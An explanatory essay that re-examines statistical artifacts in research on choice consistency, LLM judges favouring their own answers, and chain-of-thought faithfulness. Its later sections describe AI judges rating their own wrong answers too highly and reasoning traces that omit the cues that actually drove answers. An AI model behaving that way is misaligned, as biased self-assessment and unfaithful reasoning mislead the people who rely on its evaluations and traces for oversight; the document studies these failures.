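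The models' preference for the first option in surveys also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt noted that the options were in random order, the models' score for ignoring position rose by about 40 points out of 100. The figure of 77% to 79% therefore describes their behaviour with one kind of prompt, but this does not make the original result an artifact, because users rarely add such a note.

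As with question templates, collecting thousands of answers to a single wording does not solve this. If the size of a bias varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an estimate of the average bias based on one wording will typically be off by about 20 points. With 25 independently chosen wordings, the typical error falls to 4 points. Gupta and colleagues' finding that models are biased toward heads is more secure than most because it holds on average across 50 wordings.

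## Choices and rankings that look inconsistent

A consistency test compares a subject's choices only with each other, so it seems to avoid disputes about what counts as a correct choice. Two well-known findings from such tests are that people like an option less after rejecting it, and that they sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Noise in the choices can produce both patterns, and studies of AI models now report similar ones.

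### The rejected sticker

In 2007 the psychologists Egan, Santos and Bloom tested whether four-year-olds devalue what they turn down. They found three stickers that a child had rated equally and let the child choose between two of them, A and B. The child then chose between the rejected sticker, B, and the third, C. The children took B 37% of the time. When the experimenters had handed over A without offering a choice, the children took B 53% of the time. The researchers concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less.

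The economist Keith Chen argued in a working paper, *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance*, that studies of this kind had overlooked the simpler possibility that choices reveal preferences people already have. A child who gives three stickers equal ratings on a coarse scale may still prefer some to others. Stickers A, B and C can be ranked in six ways. A child who takes A over B probably has one of the three rankings with A ahead of B: ABC, ACB or CAB. C is ahead of B in two of these. If all six rankings are equally common, these children will take B over C only a third of the time even if they never change their minds, so 50% is the wrong benchmark.

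The expected figure for B depends on how reliably the children choose. If they follow their true order in 94% of choices, it is 37%, the same as the result. If they follow it in only 80%, it is 44%, and rejection might explain the remaining drop to 37%.

A *New York Times* column by John Tierney, excerpted in the blog post *Possible Flaw in Psychological Studies* (2008), compared the mistake to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, even though only two doors remain, because the host had to avoid the prize. Likewise, the odds between stickers B and C are not even, because the child's preferences influenced the earlier choice of A over B. In both cases the odds would be even if the earlier step were random,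 as when the host opens a door blindly and happens to miss the prize, or the child takes A over B on a whim.

### Ranking, choosing and ranking again

The classic free-choice experiment dates from 1956. In a common version, people rank 15 items, choose between those they ranked 7th and 9th, and then rank all 15 again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Psychologists call the sum of these two movements "spread", and they explained these changes as people's way of reducing cognitive dissonance.

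Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that people whose tastes never change would also show spread, because any ranking contains some error. Someone who ranks a picture 9th but picks it over the 7th probably ranked it too low the first time, and will tend to rank it higher the second time, even if they make the choice after both rankings.

Earlier researchers had often used a control group that ranked the items twice without choosing between them. From the group that did choose, they dropped the people who picked their lower-ranked item, about a quarter on average. They could not drop the matching people from the control group because they did not know what those people would have chosen, so the two groups differed in their tastes.

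To address this, Chen and Risen had everyone choose, but at different times. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked art prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The spread, which choosing was supposed to cause, was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, which had not yet chosen. The older method of comparison gave a significant effect of choosing on the same data (p = 0.046).

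Their second experiment, with 100 students who expected to receive the print they chose, gave less one-sided results. The spread was 1.94 places when students chose before the second ranking and 0.94 when they chose after it (p = 0.06 for the difference). Combining the two experiments, weighted by precision, suggests that choosing adds about 0.8 places to the spread, with a standard error of 0.4. The artifact is clearly real, but these data are also consistent with a genuine effect of similar size.

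Chen and Risen also offered a proof that spread must appear even if tastes do not change. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. One doubtful step is the assumption that two items will on average be as far apart in the second ranking as in the first, since regression to the mean would normally bring them closer together. This mattered little in the experiments, because the 7th and 9th prints stayed almost exactly two places apart on average among the students who chose last. The evidence from the control group therefore does not depend on the general theorem.

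Alós-Ferrer and Shi also note that spread appears in "blind choice" experiments, where people choose without knowing which item they are getting. Such a choice cannot reveal a preference, so this is better evidence that choosing changes tastes. Arad (2013), in *Past decisions do affect future choices*, also reports demonstrating an effect experimentally. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* (2012) reports a shift that was still present after three years, but this does not rule out the artifact, because a spread that comes from stable tastes would last just as long.

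### Models that keep their first answer

An AI version of the 1956 experiment would have the same flaw, because a model's ratings also vary from run to run. But a researcher can erase a model's choice from the conversation.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested for choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt gave Gemma advice from another, invented model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

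The model changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. The free-choice artifact cannot explain this gap, because the questions were the same in both conditions and a first answer revealed as much about the model's knowledge in one as in the other. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer, and it became overconfident by about 21 percentage points. With the answer hidden, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

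Kumaran and colleagues tested the alternative explanation that the model simply copied the earlier answer. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly.

Another explanation is that an earlier answer is evidence. A model that gives varying answers could sensibly treat its previous one as a second opinion. But an answer from another model would usually be evidence too, and when the researchers attributed the displayed answer to another model, showing or hiding it made little difference (31.3% and 33.2%). The finding therefore stands, and it agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' result that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. It does not show that the model has anything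 like a motive to justify itself. (The artifact is also an unlikely explanation for the essay results in *Kernels of Selfhood*, where the researchers steered GPT-4o towards one side.)

In the same experiment, Gemma also made the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to opposing advice when it could not see its initial answer. Even when it was told that the adviser was right 50% of the time and that this was chance level, it usually switched answers unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Advice at chance level on a two-way question contains no information, so this is a mistake under any reasonable norm.

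### How noise makes a cycle

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Without this property, no ranking can describe them. Suppose a judge has a true ranking, A then B then C, but reports each comparison correctly only 80% of the time. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle:

- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%

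The judge will therefore appear intransitive on 16% of triples. For a reliability of p, the rate is p(1 − p), which is 9% at 90% reliability and 25% for a judge who flips a coin. The rate is lower if A and C are further apart and so easier to compare. With 95% reliability on that pair and 80% on the others, it is 7%.

Repeating the comparisons removes most of this inconsistency. If the judge compares each pair 21 times, the majority will favour the wrong item in only about one pair in 1,000. When two items are almost tied, even many comparisons may not show which is ahead.

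In his 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people's preferences can form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. One set of gambles ran in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A person choosing between neighbouring gambles may ignore the small difference in odds and take the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles is too large to ignore, so the same person may choose the last, which completes a cycle. To allow for noise, Tversky had people make the same choices repeatedly and counted A as preferred to B if they chose A at least half the time. He reported that some people were intransitive by this rule.

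In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They objected that a cycle in majority choices does not imply a cycle in anyone's preferences at any one time. Suppose a person's ranking changes with mood and is ABC, BCA or CAB, each a third of the time. Each ranking is transitive, yet the person will choose A over B in two thirds of the choices between them, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often.

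Under any mixture of rankings, the chances of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to at most 2, because no single ranking satisfies all three. The total for the person with changing moods is exactly 2. A person who made each of these choices 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many of the studies were consistent with mixtures of rankings.

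They concluded that clear evidence of intransitivity was lacking, which is a weaker claim than that people are transitive. A mixture can fit many patterns of data, so a good fit does not strongly support it. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor report that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on the evidence.

### Language models and Tversky's gambles

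Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 gambles from Tversky's study and a later study. They showed each pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. They tested the choices against both Tversky's majority rule and the mixture of rankings, and found only 11 clear failures in 600 tests.

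This design handles noise well, but the test is easy to pass. Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble exactly half the time and satisfy both rules. The low failure rate therefore does not show that the models had preferences about the gambles.

### AI judges and three-way contradictions

Developers often rank AI models by having another model judge pairs of answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether such judges are transitive. They took answers from three models to each of 805 instructions and had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compare every pair, twice in each order. They averaged the four results for each pair into a preference between 0 and 1. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions,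 depending on the three models compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9% to 22.9%.

Most of these cases come from the scoring rule, which counts any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Suppose a judge's preference is 0.515 for A over B, 0.515 for B over C, and 0.53 for A over C. These numbers fit a single scale of quality, but the rule turns them into two ties and a win, which counts as a contradiction. Without the tie rule, the contradiction rates fall to between 0.2% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and to 2.0% or less for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

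Xu and colleagues adopted the rule because GPT-3.5-Turbo often failed to distinguish good answers from bad ones, and they suspected that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, then decided its verdicts. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly transitive but still a poor judge. This is a reason to measure accuracy separately, but it does not justify counting near-ties as cycles.

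They also conclude that position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, is not the only cause of intransitivity, and that the judge's own reasoning contributes. Their evidence for this is thin. In the comparison with the highest rate for GPT-4-Turbo, 68 instructions counted as intransitive. On 67 of them, swapping the order had reversed at least one of the judge's verdicts. Among the 217 instructions where no verdict depended on order, there was one case. (Position bias need not have caused all 67, because a swap is also more likely to reverse a verdict when two answers are equally good.)

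Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall comparisons among 20 models. One cycle appeared when they kept only one randomly ordered judgment per comparison, as we would expect from noise. A later paper on training judges, *ELSPR* (2025), nevertheless describes GPT-4's intransitivity as significant and as something that "severely undermines" the results.

The more serious failure in these data is that the order of the answers affects the verdict. When GPT-4-Turbo compared closely matched models, swapping the two answers reversed about 40% of its verdicts. A transitivity test that averages the two orders will not detect this inconsistency, but it still affects a developer who runs each comparison only once.

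### One noisy ranking or several rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the noise explanation directly. Seven open models compared all pairs of 50 items in four tasks: city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes, and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers repeated every comparison, used four wordings and both orders of each pair, and randomised the labels.

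They then ran the kind of null simulation this question requires, using a simulated judge with one ranking and random noise. If such a judge ranks A above B and B above C, it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. The real models broke this rule more often than the simulated judge in nearly all cases, and they still did so when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

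This is good evidence against simple noise, but a model can break the rule without having a cycle in its preferences. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 80% breaks the rule but still clearly ranks them A, B, C. The simulation also assumes that noise affects every item equally. If some items are harder to judge than others, a model with a single ranking can break the rule too. Chawla and colleagues show one cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed an athlete rather than an executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, so one example is little evidence of how common cycles are.

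They propose that each model switches between several rankings, like the person with changing moods. A statistical model with up to five rankings often predicted held-out comparisons better than one with a single ranking, especially for the half-lives and the car dilemmas. This supports the proposal, though they have no independent check that the inferred rankings exist inside the models. On the factual tasks, the switching is an error whatever its cause. For example, Denver came 41st in DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking of 50 US cities by population, but 3rd in two others.

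### Moral rankings that appear after averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided sampling noise by reading the probabilities that a model assigned to its two possible replies, "1" and "2", instead of collecting repeated answers. Five models, including GPT-5.2, judged which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs, such as cheating in a race or throwing a cat across a room, came in six sets of seven, which gave 21 pairs per set. Each model judged each set in two orders, for a total of 60 tests.

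In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues present this as weak structure, but it looks stronger when compared with chance. Only 0.24% of the possible ways to decide 21 pairs form a ranking, so a model that decided each pair at random would have about a 13% chance of passing on any of the 60 sets. The test is also strict, because one cycle among 35 triples fails a set, even if the probabilities involved are 51% and 49%. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, so Chawla and colleagues' explanation does not easily apply to these models.

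Reversing the order of each pair disrupted the results more, changing the ranking, or the places where a ranking failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok's ranking almost reversed. This failure does not depend on sampling noise or on any view about which wrong is worse. But the result covers only immediate answers, because the researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities.

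Averaging hid nearly all of the inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. None of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12 separate sets fitted a mixture, but their average did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from that model's individual sets.

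## Models that judge their own answers

AI judges often compare another model's answer with one of their own. If a judge shows self-preference, meaning it rates its own answers higher than they deserve, a benchmark that relies on it will rank that model too high. If developers use the judge's scores as the reward in training, the error can grow with each round, because the model learns to write what it already favours.

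In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of unlabelled news summaries, one written by the model doing the judging and the other by another model or a person. They measured self-preference as the average probability the judge gave to its own summary, and all three models favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Among versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with extra training, those that recognised their own summaries better also favoured them more.

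### When the judge wrote the better answer

A model that prefers its own answers 80% of the time may be right, since a better model should win most of its comparisons. Panickssery and colleagues partly addressed this objection by adding together two models' preferences for their own summaries. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% preference over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% preference over GPT-4's, they cannot both be right about quality. The actual totals did exceed 100%, which shows that at least one judge is wrong but not which one.

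Later studies used independent labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, chose mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, whose answers a computer can check. Better models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to do so. On mathematics questions where exactly one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues called this harmful self-preference and found more of it in stronger models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) extended the approach to open-ended questions, using labels from a panel of other models.

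Another solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge each other's answers. The obvious measure, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, had a 0.95 correlation with the strength of that family's answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased (+16 points) and the Yi judge unbiased (−0.4). They then compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other three judges. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3 to 8 points, and the Yi and Qwen judges did so equally (7.6 points each).

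### When the judge failed the question

The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B comes only from questions that the model had answered wrongly. This creates a selection effect, because a model that cannot solve a problem is usually a poor judge of solutions to it. If it can't tell two answers apart and picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time. If it treats a mistaken method as correct, it will choose nearly any answer that uses the method, including its own. A strong model makes few mistakes, and probably makes them where the wrong answer looks convincing, so a high figure is unsurprising even if authorship has no effect on its choices.

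Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, begin by splitting a judge's overall bias in two:

bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − M)

A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, U is how often it votes for itself when its answer is worse, and M is how often it does so when its answer is better. The first term is the credit the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and the second is the credit it withholds when its answer is better.

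Suppose a model judges 100 comparisons between its own answer and another, and its own answer is better in 70 of them. It picks its own answer in 60 of those 70 and in 15 of the other 30. That is 75 picks when the correct number is 70, so its bias is +5 points. This is the difference between the 15 times it wrongly picked its own answer and the 10 times it wrongly rejected it. If it had wrongly rejected its own answer five more times, the bias would be zero, even though it would still have wrongly picked its own answer 15 times.

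The control estimates how many of those 15 votes come from poor judgment. For each of the 30 comparisons that the judge should have lost, the researchers replace its answer with one from another model that also lost to the same opponent, and ask the judge again. If several models qualify, they average the results. If the judge votes for 12 of the 30 substitutes, poor judgment explains 12 of the 15 votes. Only the excess of 3 in 30, or 10 percentage points, counts as self-preference.

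### What the control removes

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier set-ups, including the three that used summaries, checkable answers and a panel's labels. They tested 16 judges on nine data sets. They report the results inconsistently. In the abstract, 51% of the findings stay significant, and in the introduction, 44% show no self-preference or a negative value. Of the 54 results in the main table, 28 (52%) are significantly above zero and 21 (39%) are at or below zero. Chance alone would produce about three significant results at most, so some self-preference remains after the control is applied.

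In the headline figure, poor judgment accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. This is the average reduction across 50 of the 54 results, and including the other four, for news summaries, raises it to 93.5%. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured the substitutes over its own answers, and in the average these offset real self-preference elsewhere. Among the 28 results that stayed significant, the average reduction was about 75%, and the judges still gave their own losing answers a vote share about 10 percentage points higher than they gave the substitutes.

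The table shows the share of the vote that some of the judges gave to losing answers. MMLU is a knowledge test, MATH500 a mathematics test, AlpacaEval a set of everyday requests, and XSUM a set of news articles to summarise.

| Judge and test | Own answer (%) | Substitute (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
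| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 42.4 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference also persisted on programming questions, though its MATH500 result is based on only 20 wrong answers. The small Llama-3.2-3B showed no self-preference on any of the three tests with checkable answers. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B favoured themselves on some tests but not others, so it makes little sense to call a model self-preferring without naming the task.

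The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less if they reasoned in writing before voting. With the control in place, the excess was smaller with written reasoning for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU (9.7 points, compared with 23.3 without it) but larger for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500 (18.4, compared with −2.8).

As further evidence that uncertainty drives the votes, Roytburg and colleagues note that judges were about equally uncertain about their own answers and the substitutes. This is weak evidence because, by their measure, a judge that gives its own answer 70% and the substitute 30% is equally uncertain about both, even though it clearly favours its own answer.

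### Whether the substitutes are equally bad

Two answers that lose to the same opponent need not be equally bad. One wrong solution may contain a small error in the last line, while another makes no sense. Judges and their substitutes had similar success rates overall (a correlation of 0.85), but their losing answers may still have differed in quality.

For news summaries, GPT-4 and its substitutes seem poorly matched. The substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and GPT-4 gave their losing summaries 70% of the vote. If GPT-4 simply had trouble telling summaries apart, the figure would be near 50%. Perhaps these summaries were quite good and lost only narrowly. The labels came from GPT-5, and if GPT-5 favours other OpenAI models, GPT-4's summaries would have had to be clearly worse to lose. In either case, the comparison could hide a real preference by GPT-4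 for its own summaries, so it does not rule one out.

An appendix reports a stricter version of the control, which uses only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tests, an excess remained for Llama-3.3-70B (13 points), Qwen2.5-32B (12) and Qwen2.5-72B (8), with standard errors of about 2.5 points. The other eight judges were at or below zero. These averages need some caution, because the same appendix lists Gemma-2-27B at −7 points under the ordinary control, while that model's three results in the main table are all positive.

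The two versions of the control measure different things. Suppose a judge wrongly picks B as the answer to a question, and votes for B whoever wrote it. Its own wrong answer is always B, but other models' wrong answers are B only half the time. The ordinary control will show self-preference and the stricter one will not. The stricter control is right if the question is whether the judge favours a text because it wrote it. But a benchmark that uses this judge will still overrate the judge's model, since the judge accepts all of its own mistakes and only half of everyone else's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges in practice passed wrong answers that matched their own, which particularly helped models from the same company or family.

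Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) may have measured the same thing in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked models whether programs would pass specific tests, and compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures and those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own. Its failures were on harder problems, but among problems of similar difficulty the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and zero in the easiest group. For the open model GPT-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6 to about 1 on the hardest problems. Difficulty alone can't explain GPT-5's ratio, but a model that misunderstands a task when it writes a program may well misunderstand it again as a judge. Comparing GPT-5's verdicts on its own programs with its verdicts on other models' programs that make the same error would show how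 much of the 20-fold difference is due to authorship.

The control can also subtract real bias if the judge favours texts that resemble its own. Suppose a judge gives 60% of the vote to its own wrong answers, 55% to those of a similar model and 40% to those of an unfamiliar one. The measured self-preference is 5 points if the similar model is the substitute and 20 if the unfamiliar one is. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family changed little. But models from different families can also be similar, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges gave higher scores to models that answer questions as they do.

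A likely reason is familiarity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges overrate text that is easy for them to predict, whether or not they wrote it. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, their estimate of family preference fell by 61%. On this account, a judge favors its own model's answers because few texts are as familiar to it, rather than because they are its own.

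### Human ratings as the measure of quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression that needs no substitutes and includes good answers as well as bad ones. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness, and the same nine models acted as judges. In simplified form, the statistical model is

judge's score = a + b × human score + s (if the answer is its own) + f (if it comes from a relative)

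Each judge has its own a and b, so a lenient judge does not look biased. The coefficient s is self-preference, and f is preference for other models of the same family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their families. The effects were around 0.02, about as large as the gap between the two leading models, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.

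An effect that small could come from noise in the human ratings. Suppose an unbiased judge's own answers are truly 0.04 better than the others, and half the variance in the ratings within each group is noise. The estimate of b will then be half its true value, so the analysis will attribute only 0.02 of the difference to quality and the other 0.02 to self-preference. This artifact makes strong models seem to favour themselves and weak ones to mark themselves down, which partly matches the results. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because the older GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured itself, and the results were similar when other models' ratings replaced the human ones.

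The regression also doesn't account for questions the judge could not answer, so the second confound remains. It has an advantage over the matched-answer control because it estimates family preference separately, while the control might remove it. The two studies tested mostly different judges, so neither confirms or refutes the other's results for particular models.

### Current models as medical judges

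Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models each answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B (0.32). Showing the names reduced the average gap by 0.09 places, so hiding them does not remove the bias.

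The older measure, the rate at which a judge prefers its own answer, would have been misleading here. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answer above only 30% of its competitors, yet still placed it 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own above 99.4%, but the other judges also placed its answers second on average. It could therefore gain only about one place, and it gained 0.97, so the size of that gap doesn't clearly show that its bias is mild.

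Holding the answer fixed removes the first confound but not the second. A judge that is mistaken about a treatment will still rank its own answer too high because of that mistake. The other seven judges may also share an error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones because they shared errors. Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed a physician review, which would help distinguish a biased judge from one that was right when the panel was wrong.

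## Reading patterns in reasoning traces and error sequences

Many models write out their working before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, gives an analyst much more to study than the answer alone, but also more chances to pick out a pattern after the fact and to mistake a difference between easy and hard questions for a fault in the model's reasoning.

### Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged

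Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as the share of multiple-choice questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. They argued that if the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning. In one family of models, this share was lowest for a mid-sized model and higher for smaller and larger ones. They concluded that models must reach a certain level of ability before they reason faithfully, and that faithfulness declines above this level.

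Two kinds of model will score high on this measure whatever their reasoning is like. A model that gets 95% of questions right both with and without reasoning must give the same answer at least 90% of the time. A model that cannot do the task and always picks option A will give the same answer every time. A family that runs from weak to strong models could therefore have high scores at both ends without any difference in faithfulness.

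Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three other families of models and corrected for the models' preference for certain answer letters. They divided the original measure by how often a model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. This largely removed the weakest models' high scores. The corrected measure also rose with accuracy, and a linear fit explained 74% of its variance, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that it measures faithfulness.

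Their doubt is justified, but the correction creates part of that correlation. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 1 (100% ÷ 100%), and so does a model that guesses at random (25% ÷ 25%). A model that is always right scores 4, because reasoning never changes its letter, while shuffling leaves the right answer under the same letter only a quarter of the time. The ratio depends on how much the model's choices depend on the content of the options, which is close to measuring accuracy. An unchanged answer also does not make the reasoning false, which is a simpler argument against the original measure. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can still work it out honestly by addition.

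Differences between groups can mislead here too. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning was less faithful in languages where its average confidence was higher, with a correlation of −0.97. Within each language, the correlation between confidence and faithfulness was only −0.01. A model's confidence in a particular answer is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the reasoning behind that answer is faithful.

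### Reversed questions and unmentioned cues

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of reversed questions. One pair asks whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and no to the second in 126 of 200. In one trace it compared hemispheres, and in another, for the reversed question, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents.

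The researchers collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions: accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions, the model's answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and the model did worse on the version where that lean favoured the wrong answer. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

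A model that answered by coin flip would meet the first condition in about 4% of pairs but would almost never lean by 5 points over a group of 100 pairs, so the two conditions together screen out pure guessing. Some chance results still get through. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified. Regression to the mean would produce a drop like this. Accuracy doesn't explain the results either, since two versions of Claude Sonnet with broadly similar accuracy had rates of 1.84% and 0.45%.

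The inconsistency is therefore real, but its cause is less certain. Reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls, and the trace may be a faithful record of those facts. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. As evidence against it, they report that they could partly read the lean towards yes or no from the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

Another approach is to plant a cue and see whether the trace mentions it. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) gave models each question twice, once with a cue pointing to the right answer and once with a cue pointing to a wrong one. They then examined the cases in which the model answered correctly with the first cue and incorrectly with the second. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, often named the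 cue as a reason. Other models almost never did. Even the reasoning models seldom mentioned subtler cues, such as the order of the options.

This way of selecting cases also includes changes that the cue did not cause. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with the helpful hint and 60 with the misleading one. If its answers under the two hints are independent, 32 questions will go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The misleading hint cannot explain the 12, so roughly 12 of the 32 are probably due to chance, and in those cases there was no influence for the trace to mention. Including them makes the measured rate of naming cues too low, but a rate near zero would still be near zero after correction.

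A measure of faithfulness can be distinct from accuracy. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step depends on earlier text that does not logically support it, and found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between this dependence and correctness.

### Long traces and hard questions

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), studies consistently find that accuracy first rises with trace length and then falls, a decline researchers call overthinking. But models also tend to write more on harder questions, which they get wrong more often.

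Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The model writes a short trace for 80% of the easy ones and a long trace for 80% of the hard ones, with these results:

| Questions | Accuracy with short traces | Accuracy with long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 94% |
| Hard | 39% | 44% |
| All | 79% | 54% |

Long traces are 5 points more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but 25 points less accurate overall, because most of them come from hard questions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compares average trace length and accuracy across areas of mathematics and reports that longer traces often go with lower accuracy. That comparison cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of each area's difficulty.

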